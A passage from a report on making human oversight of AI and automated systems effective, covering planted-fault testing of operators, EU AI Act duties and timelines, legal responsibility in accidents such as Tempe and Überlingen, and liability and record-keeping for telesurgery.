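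Planting faults also lets testers check whether operators who seem careful find problems. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants oversaw an AI agent in six programming tasks. Two tasks had no defect, two had an obvious one and two had a silent one. The study distinguishes between perceived oversight (how thorough people think they were), behavioural oversight (how they looked for evidence) and effective oversight (whether they found and dealt with the defect). An operator can feel thorough and open ten displays without finding the fault, so only effective oversight should decide whether the control room passes.

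Some tests can take place during live work, as when airport security inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage. A control room could show operators a false recommendation in the same way, provided that software blocks their response from reaching the equipment and the test ends at once if a real problem begins. Surgical teams should use simulators, because even a brief distraction could injure a patient.

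### What 60 faults can show

Suppose operators correct all 60 planted faults in time. Their true miss rate could still be about 5%. The upper limit at 95% confidence comes from the following equation:

(1 − miss rate)^number of faults = 0.05

If a team catches all 60 faults in a test, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of faults gives nearly the same result. A team that misses 5% of faults would still catch all 60 in about one test out of 22.

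| Planted faults | Missed | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 60 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

A control room that plants one fault per week for each of its 12 operators would need five weeks to plant 60 faults and almost six months to plant 300. It can realistically show that operators miss fewer than 1 fault in 20, or fewer than 1 in 100 with the longer test. If safety requires them to miss fewer than 1 in 1,000, the company can't show this by testing and shouldn't rely on operators alone.

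The calculation assumes that every fault has the same chance of being missed, which is rarely true. If 11 operators never miss a fault and the twelfth misses half of them, the average miss rate is only about 4%, but the plant is much less safe whenever the twelfth is on duty. Managers should break down the results by operator and type of fault. They should use them to improve training and screens rather than to punish people, since operators who fear a bad score may start overriding the AI at the slightest doubt.

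Planted faults also tend to make operators look better than they are, because weekly tests may happen far more often than real failures. One reason to continue live tests permanently is that they can keep operators as alert as they were during the trial.

Measuring false overrides also requires a large sample. To show that operators override fewer than 1% of correct recommendations, a company needs about 300 correct recommendations with no overrides. Normal work provides plenty of them, but an expert has to confirm afterwards that the AI was right.

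### When to remove the person or the AI

The pattern of failures indicates what to change.

| Test result | Likely remedy |
|---|---|
| Operators notice the fault but act too late | Earlier alarm, faster control or automatic cut-off |
| They catch it only when told to look | Fewer other duties, shorter watches |
| They miss it even when told to look | Independent measurement on the screen, training |
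| Their false overrides do more harm than they prevent | Automatic protection, with people reviewing cases afterwards |
| They do as well without the AI | Remove the AI from this task |

An invented example shows when to take people out of the fast loop, in which someone must react to each event as it happens. An AI at a plant gives ten dangerous commands a year, and tests show that operators stop 80% of them in time. With operators alone, the plant would have two accidents a year. With only an independent cut-off that fails 1 time in 100, it would have one accident in ten years. With both, it would have one in 50 years, provided their failures are independent.

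The operators are therefore worth keeping unless their interventions are dangerous. Suppose they also make 100 unnecessary interventions a year, and 1 in 1,000 of these causes an accident. That adds one accident every ten years, so the plant would be slightly safer with the cut-off alone. The company should then stop asking operators to judge individual commands, but only after testing the cut-off as thoroughly as it tested the operators.

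People would still oversee the system, but at a slower pace. Faas and colleagues use a classification by Baum and Laux, in which people can oversee a system beforehand by setting limits, during operation, or afterwards by reviewing records. They point out that someone who routinely approves every output provides no oversight. Removing such an approval step loses little protection and gives the person time to study the AI's failures.

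A company should remove the AI if operators can't catch its dangerous errors in time and neither a cut-off nor a safe state can limit the harm. It should also remove the AI if operators using conventional automation do better on the same simulated cases than those using the AI. Removing one function may be enough. For example, the company could stop the AI from hiding alarms while still letting it search maintenance records.

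Before removing the AI, the company has to test whether its staff can still run the system without it. If they can't, the company may have to reduce output or close part of the system while they practise.

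## Who must oversee, and who answers for harm?

The European Union's AI Act puts the duty to oversee an AI system on the companies that build and use it, not on the person monitoring it. After an accident, however, criminal courts, civil courts and employers decide who is punished and who pays, mostly under older laws, and they can still hold that person responsible.

### What the AI Act asks of companies

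Under the Act, the provider develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer uses it. A power company that builds its own software can be both.

Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. According to the legal text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to:

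- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The second item is the weakest, because a paragraph in the manual can make an operator aware of automation bias without making a wrong recommendation easier to spot. The last item is hard to apply to surgery or a power grid, which have no simple safe state. The Act qualifies the whole list with "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could presumably offer a switch back to conventional control instead of a full stop.

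Providers can build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed, and report serious incidents immediately.

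"Authority" may be the most useful word in Article 26. The operators at Yokkaichi who telephoned to ask whether they could stop the AI had the training but apparently were not sure they had the authority. An employer could state that authority in one sentence of a job description.

Neither article limits the number of machines per overseer or sets a maximum response time, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the Act normally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It does not require a second person for any other use, including commands that could cut off a city's electricity.

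### Which systems are high-risk, and from when

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules by 12 or 16 months, depending on the type of system. The table follows the amended law as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

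| Setting | Do the high-risk duties apply? | From |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic control, electricity, gas, heating, water | Yes, to AI used as a safety component | 2 December 2027 |
| Surgery | Yes, to AI that is a medical device or its safety component, if the device needs outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Factories and process plants | Partly, depending on the equipment | 2 August 2028 |
| Driverless cars | Not directly, because EU vehicle law covers them | No date in the Act |
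| Trading | No | – |

The rules are least clear for factories. Chemical plants are not on the Act's list of critical infrastructure, but safety components of pressure equipment or of equipment for explosive atmospheres can be high-risk. Under the amendment, the Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write the high-risk requirements into the EU's machinery rules, and these should apply by 2 August 2028, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

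Older systems may remain exempt for longer. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a system already in use on the relevant date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities' systems are an exception, and the Act originally gave them until August 2030 to comply. A private grid company could therefore run an unchanged AI system for years without having to meet the duties in Articles 14 and 26.

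Much depends on what counts as a "safety component". The introduction to the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), ties this to the purpose the provider intends. AI meant only to optimise performance does not count, but the amended Act makes an exception for AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. A supplier could call its controller an optimiser, as the one at Yokkaichi arguably is, but the controller would still count if a wrong valve position could cause an explosion. Separate protection equipment would strengthen the supplier's case that it does not.

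*Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples from the European Commission, illustrates the boundary between high-risk AI and other AI. AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights is high-risk, while software that only analyses traffic flow is not. The line is harder to follow for electricity. AI that detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdowns is high-risk, but AI that detects anomalies for an operator to check is not, because it only informs the operator's decision.

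The Commission also exempts software that warns a grid control room of a likely outage. It reasons that the operator has other safeguards, and that a false warning does not itself cause an outage. But it overlooks that software can cause harm by failing to warn, even if it controls no equipment. Operators who get used to reliable warnings may stop looking for trouble that the software has not flagged, as FirstEnergy's operators did when their alarms stopped in 2003.

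The draft guidance is stricter about recruitment. According to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), a recruitment system can be high-risk even when a person formally makes the final decision, because the test is how much the AI influences that decision. The same test would suit control rooms better than asking whether the software acts by itself. The Commission could still make that change, since the examples come from guidelines it released for consultation in May 2026, as William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reported.

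### Remote vehicles in Britain and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility before a car goes on the road. Each self-driving vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how it drives. If the vehicle needs someone on board who can take over, that person is the "user-in-charge" and cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. A robotaxi has no such person, so a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems during the journey. The government aims to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

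The Act counts a vehicle as driving autonomously only if no individual is controlling it, or monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention. A company therefore cannot make a car safe enough by having a remote worker watch it constantly, ready to brake. Responding to a car's occasional requests for guidance seems compatible with the definition, but a helper who has to keep watching after sending the car somewhere unusual comes close to the monitoring that the definition rules out.

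Companies and their senior managers can commit a crime by giving false safety information or withholding it. This makes it riskier for a company to let an employee take the blame for a fault that managers knew about.

In 2023, the Law Commission of England and Wales advised the government to ban remote driving unless a safety driver is in the car or within sight of it, or the company has a licence. It also advised that remote drivers should not be prosecuted for problems beyond their control, such as a failed connection. Few proposals deal so directly with the unfairness of blaming remote operators for technical faults such as delayed video.

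American states handle traffic violations by driverless cars differently. A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator under traffic law. This suggests that Waymo, not the agent in Michigan who had answered "No", was responsible when its car passed the school bus in Austin. In California, a law due to apply from July 2026 will let police send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

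Florida requires a "remote human operator" to be in the United States and hold an American driving licence. The definition includes someone who only monitors the vehicle, but it is less clear whether it includes an adviser who only answers questions. California's Senate Bill 1246 will require a licence only for remote drivers. The Austin case suggests that exempting advisers is too lenient.

### Gaps, crumple zones and buffers

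Laws can name a responsible party, but philosophers have asked whether anyone deserves the blame when a learning machine causes harm. Andreas Matthias set out the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they know how it will behave and can control it. But the behaviour of a machine that learns from experience depends partly on what it encounters in use, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict or control it. On Matthias's view, it would therefore be unjust to blame either of them, and there is no one else to blame.

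The argument applies only to machines whose behaviour could not have been predicted, and few of the failures described so far involved one. FirstEnergy's alarms, Knight's router and Citigroup's order screen did not learn. In each case so many people contributed that blame is hard to divide, but they are still responsible. The controller at Yokkaichi fits better because it moved valves in ways its operators had not thought of. Yet people chose to install it, set its limits and kept a means of stopping it, and they could answer for those choices even if they could not have predicted a particular movement.

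Deborah Johnson, a scholar of technology ethics, made a related reply in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015). She argued that a responsibility gap is not inevitable, because it depends on what people decide about responsibility while they develop and adopt the technology. Under the British law on driverless cars, for example, a company that accepts an authorisation also accepts responsibility for driving that it cannot predict in detail, much as a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite that nobody foresaw.

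Others point out that firms are already held responsible for harm even when they have done nothing blameworthy. Employers usually pay for harm their staff cause at work, and manufacturers pay for defective products without proof of carelessness. These rules settle who pays compensation, but they don't fully address Matthias's concern, which was moral blame. A bereaved family may want an admission of fault as well as a payment.

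The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish raised almost the opposite concern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. A control room light showed whether the plant had sent a valve the signal to close, not whether the valve had closed, but early accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes.

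Elish's idea describes something that can happen, but two or three accidents chosen to illustrate it cannot establish how often it does. It can also lead people to excuse too much, because an operator may be the nearest person to an accident and still have been careless. Each case therefore requires asking how much control the operator had and whether they used it.

Missy Cummings, who criticised Waymo over the San Francisco outage, argued in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) that a computer screen can act as a "moral buffer". It puts physical and emotional distance between operators and the consequences of their actions, and lets them regard the computer as the one that decided. She was writing about systems such as weapon controls, where a click may kill someone far away.

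Cummings drew on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. About 65% went to the highest level when that person was in another room, compared with 40% when both were in the same room. This is evidence that distance has an effect, but Milgram's participants were obeying a person who stood beside them, while grid operators and remote surgeons are trying to protect the people their work affects. The experiments therefore don't show that distance weakens these operators' sense of responsibility, though it may do so through boredom or habit.

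A better screen could reduce the moral buffer. Cummings's argument implies that designers should show the consequences of a command and avoid wording that makes the computer appear to be deciding. The prompt "Disconnect 40,000 customers, including one hospital?" would make it clearer to an operator who is acting than "Execute recommendation 3?"

### How AI shifts blame in experiments

Experiments support part of Elish's concern. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge fatal crashes in which a person and a car shared control and either could have corrected the other. When only one had made a mistake, participants mainly blamed that one, but when both had, they blamed the person more than the car.

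AI advice can also create evidence against its user. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asking participants to act as jurors in a hypothetical lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed.

| What participants learned about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was used | 56% |
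| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 73% |
| The AI flagged it, but most of its flags are false alarms | 49% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time, so an operator who wrongly overrules an AI might face harsher judgement than one who made the same error without an AI. That would give operators a selfish reason to follow advice they doubt. The last row suggests that a company could reduce this problem by recording how often its AI raises false alarms, because the record can show why a reasonable operator dismissed one. Real verdicts might differ, though, because the participants read a short summary and a real jury would hear experts from both sides for days.

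People's own sense of responsibility also shifts. In the drone experiment *Don't blame me*, participants without a meaningful choice saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. They may have been judging accurately rather than making excuses. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. If operators in that position feel less responsible than their job description makes them, the job description may need correcting.

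### Who was punished after Tempe and Überlingen

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat, but she had the same job as a remote overseer, which was to watch an automated system that rarely needed her and step in when it failed.

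The NTSB, the US accident investigators, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly changed how it classified her, but never classified her as a pedestrian. When it calculated that a collision was likely, it delayed braking for one second, which Uber had programmed it to do to prevent unnecessary stops. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. Vasquez had repeatedly looked down at her phone, which was streaming a television programme, and looked up about a second before the crash.

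The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road. It listed four contributing factors: Uber's inadequate safety procedures, its poor supervision of safety drivers, Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one.

In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez, originally charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family.

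The outcome partly fits Elish's theory, because the only person convicted was the one nearest to the crash. But Vasquez could brake and steer, and an attentive driver could probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe. Her guilt does not excuse Uber, which gave one person the monotonous job of watching a car that could not be relied on to brake in an emergency. Decades of research had shown that attention fades in such work. Her lapse was easier to prosecute than decisions spread across a company.

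A Swiss court divided the blame differently after two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, on 1 July 2002, killing 71 people. Peter Nielsen, an air traffic controller in Zurich, was handling two workstations alone while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled a visual collision warning and the main telephone lines. Nielsen noticed the conflict less than a minute before the collision and told one crew to descend, while that aircraft's own warning system issued an instruction to climb.

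Nielsen was never tried, because a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed him in 2004. In 2007 the court convicted four managers and staff of Skyguide, the air traffic control company, of negligent homicide. Three received suspended prison sentences and one was fined. The court acquitted four other employees. The convictions concerned how the company had organised the night shift, so the court held responsible the people who could have changed it.

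The regulators in the Knight and Citigroup cases likewise fined the firms. Civil juries can split responsibility in a way that criminal courts can't. In 2025 a Florida jury considered a fatal crash in which a driver using Tesla's Autopilot had reached for a dropped phone. It assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to the driver and one-third to Tesla, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, mostly as punishment. Tesla said it would appeal.

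These cases are too few and too different to show how often operators take the blame, but they suggest that the legal question affects who is blamed. A court that looks for the last person who could have prevented the accident will usually find an operator, but if it asks who decided that one tired or bored person would be enough, it will look at managers.

### A failed link between two countries

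Telesurgery adds a further difficulty, because the people involved each control something different and may answer to different courts. Suppose a surgeon in Strasbourg is removing a kidney from a patient in Madrid, and both connections fail just after she cuts into an artery. The local surgeon takes four minutes to reach the second console and stop the bleeding, and the patient suffers brain damage.

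| Party | What it controlled | What a court would want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Remote surgeon | When to cut | Did she check the connection before the risky step? |
| Local team | The takeover | Why did it take four minutes, and had they practised? |
| Hospital in Madrid | Staff, training, equipment | Did it require the local surgeon to stay in the room? |
| Robot maker | What the robot does without a signal | Did the instruments stop safely, and did the second console work at once? |
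| Network operator | The lines | Did the main and backup lines run through the same cable? |

The surgeon would have a good defence if she had checked the connection and it failed without warning. The hospital looks most exposed to liability. It knew that a connection can fail, and a local surgeon in the room was the safeguard against that. Its liability would not depend on finding the cause of the network fault.

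The network operator was the first to fail but may pay the least. Its contract is with the hospitals, and such contracts commonly limit compensation to a refund of fees. A four-minute failure might not breach the availability target recommended for telesurgery. Hospitals should therefore plan for the connection to fail and not expect the operator to pay for the consequences.

Within the EU, the patient could sue in Spain, where the injury happened, or in the defendant's home country. Spanish law would normally apply to a claim for the injury itself. If the patient had a contract with the French surgeon or her hospital, other rules might apply to a claim under that contract.

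Licensing depends on where care is considered to take place. An EU directive of 2011 treats telemedicine as provided in the country where the healthcare provider is established, which would point to France if a surgeon there operated on a patient in Spain. That works for a video consultation, but it fits poorly when a Spanish hospital supplies the operating theatre, the robot and the rest of the team. In the United States, states generally treat medicine as practised where the patient is, so a surgeon in Florida operating on a patient in Texas would normally need permission from Texas.

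Outside such shared systems, as between Shanghai and Kuwait, no common rules determine which court hears the case, and a judgment from one country may be hard to enforce in another. The hospitals can agree beforehand whose law applies and how to share the cost. They should also check that the surgeon's insurance covers a patient abroad. Their agreement generally can't remove the patient's claims under local law. The patient ought to know before the operation whom they could sue and where.

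### Product liability and the missing logs

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes some of these claims easier. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products sold for the first time after that date. Manufacturers will have to compensate people for death, injury, damaged property or lost data caused by a defective product, whether or not the manufacturer was careless. The directive explicitly includes software, and therefore AI. A robot already in use in Madrid would remain under the 1985 rules.

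Under the directive, a product that depends on an internet connection can be defective if it fails to stay safe when the connection is lost. A robot maker is not liable for a broken cable, because the directive does not treat internet access as part of the product. In the Madrid case, the patient's lawyers would focus on what the robot did in the first seconds after the signal disappeared.

Claimants still have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. If they present a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. The company can try to disprove either presumption. Once Article 14 applies, a system that its overseers had no effective way to stop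 might count as defective for that reason, which could give the article more force than its fines do.

The directive protects individuals and does not cover purely financial losses. Shareholders could not claim compensation under it after a trading failure, nor could a company that lost a day's production in a blackout.

To reconstruct what happened, a claimant would need records with synchronised clocks that show:

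- what the sensors measured, what the AI concluded from this and which software version was running
- what the operator's screen displayed, including the age of the picture
- each warning, and when somebody dismissed it
- each command, with the times of sending, arrival and effect
- delays and interruptions on the connection
- who was on duty, what else they had to do and when they had last practised a takeover

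The second item is easy to overlook. A log can prove that the system raised an alarm without proving that the operator could see it. A record of the 711 warnings at Citigroup would look damning if it didn't also show that only 18 were visible at first.

Article 26 requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatically generated logs for at least six months. Injured people normally have three years to claim under the Product Liability Directive, from when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. A patient who goes to a lawyer after a year could find that the hospital has lawfully deleted the logs, unless other rules require it to keep them longer. Surgical AI will not come under Article 26 until August 2028, about 20 months after the new liability rules start. A hospital could avoid the problem by keeping all records from an operation with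 complications until the deadline for claims has passed.

Good records protect operators as well. Vasquez's phone activity was easy to prove, but an operator whose screen froze can prove it only if the system recorded what the screen displayed.

### Can a duty to oversee make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies and argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. He finds that people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight, because they don't reliably recognise when an algorithm is wrong, and that the policies still make the algorithms look acceptable. An agency can therefore adopt a flawed system, point to the person who checks it, and blame that person when it fails.

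He proposes to reverse the burden of proof. An agency that wants to use an algorithm for a decision should first have to justify using one, and then provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives should be able to examine the justification and the evidence before the agency goes ahead.

Green's examples come from government decisions such as sentencing and welfare, where nobody may ever learn whether a decision was right. His first point is somewhat weaker in control rooms, where operators can find out whether a tank overflowed and a second sensor can give them information that the AI lacks. People do catch errors under such conditions. His second point still applies fully, because a company that can name an overseer may feel less need to buy an independent cut-off.

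The AI Act doesn't rely on human oversight alone. Article 9 requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and Article 14 aims oversight particularly at the risks that remain. Read together, the two articles don't allow a provider to leave a dangerous fault in place because somebody is watching the system. But the provider normally judges for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it may count on an overseer whose performance nobody has measured.

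The legal scholar Johann Laux accepts much of Green's diagnosis but would keep the duty to oversee. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he suggests treating overseers as democracies treat officials, whom they trust only within a system of checks. For example, overseers would have to give reasons, and some decisions would need more than one person. These checks could work for a monthly review of a grid's AI, but they are too slow for a remote surgeon whose patient is bleeding.

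Abolishing the Article 26 duty would also let a deployer run a high-risk system with nobody trained to notice a failure or authorised to stop it. The better reply to Green is to keep the duty and adopt his condition, so that a company may count a person as a safeguard only for tasks that tests have shown people can do. The operator who needs 10 minutes 40 seconds to stop a tank from overflowing, when it overflows after 10 minutes, would not count as a safeguard, and the company would have to install the cut-off.
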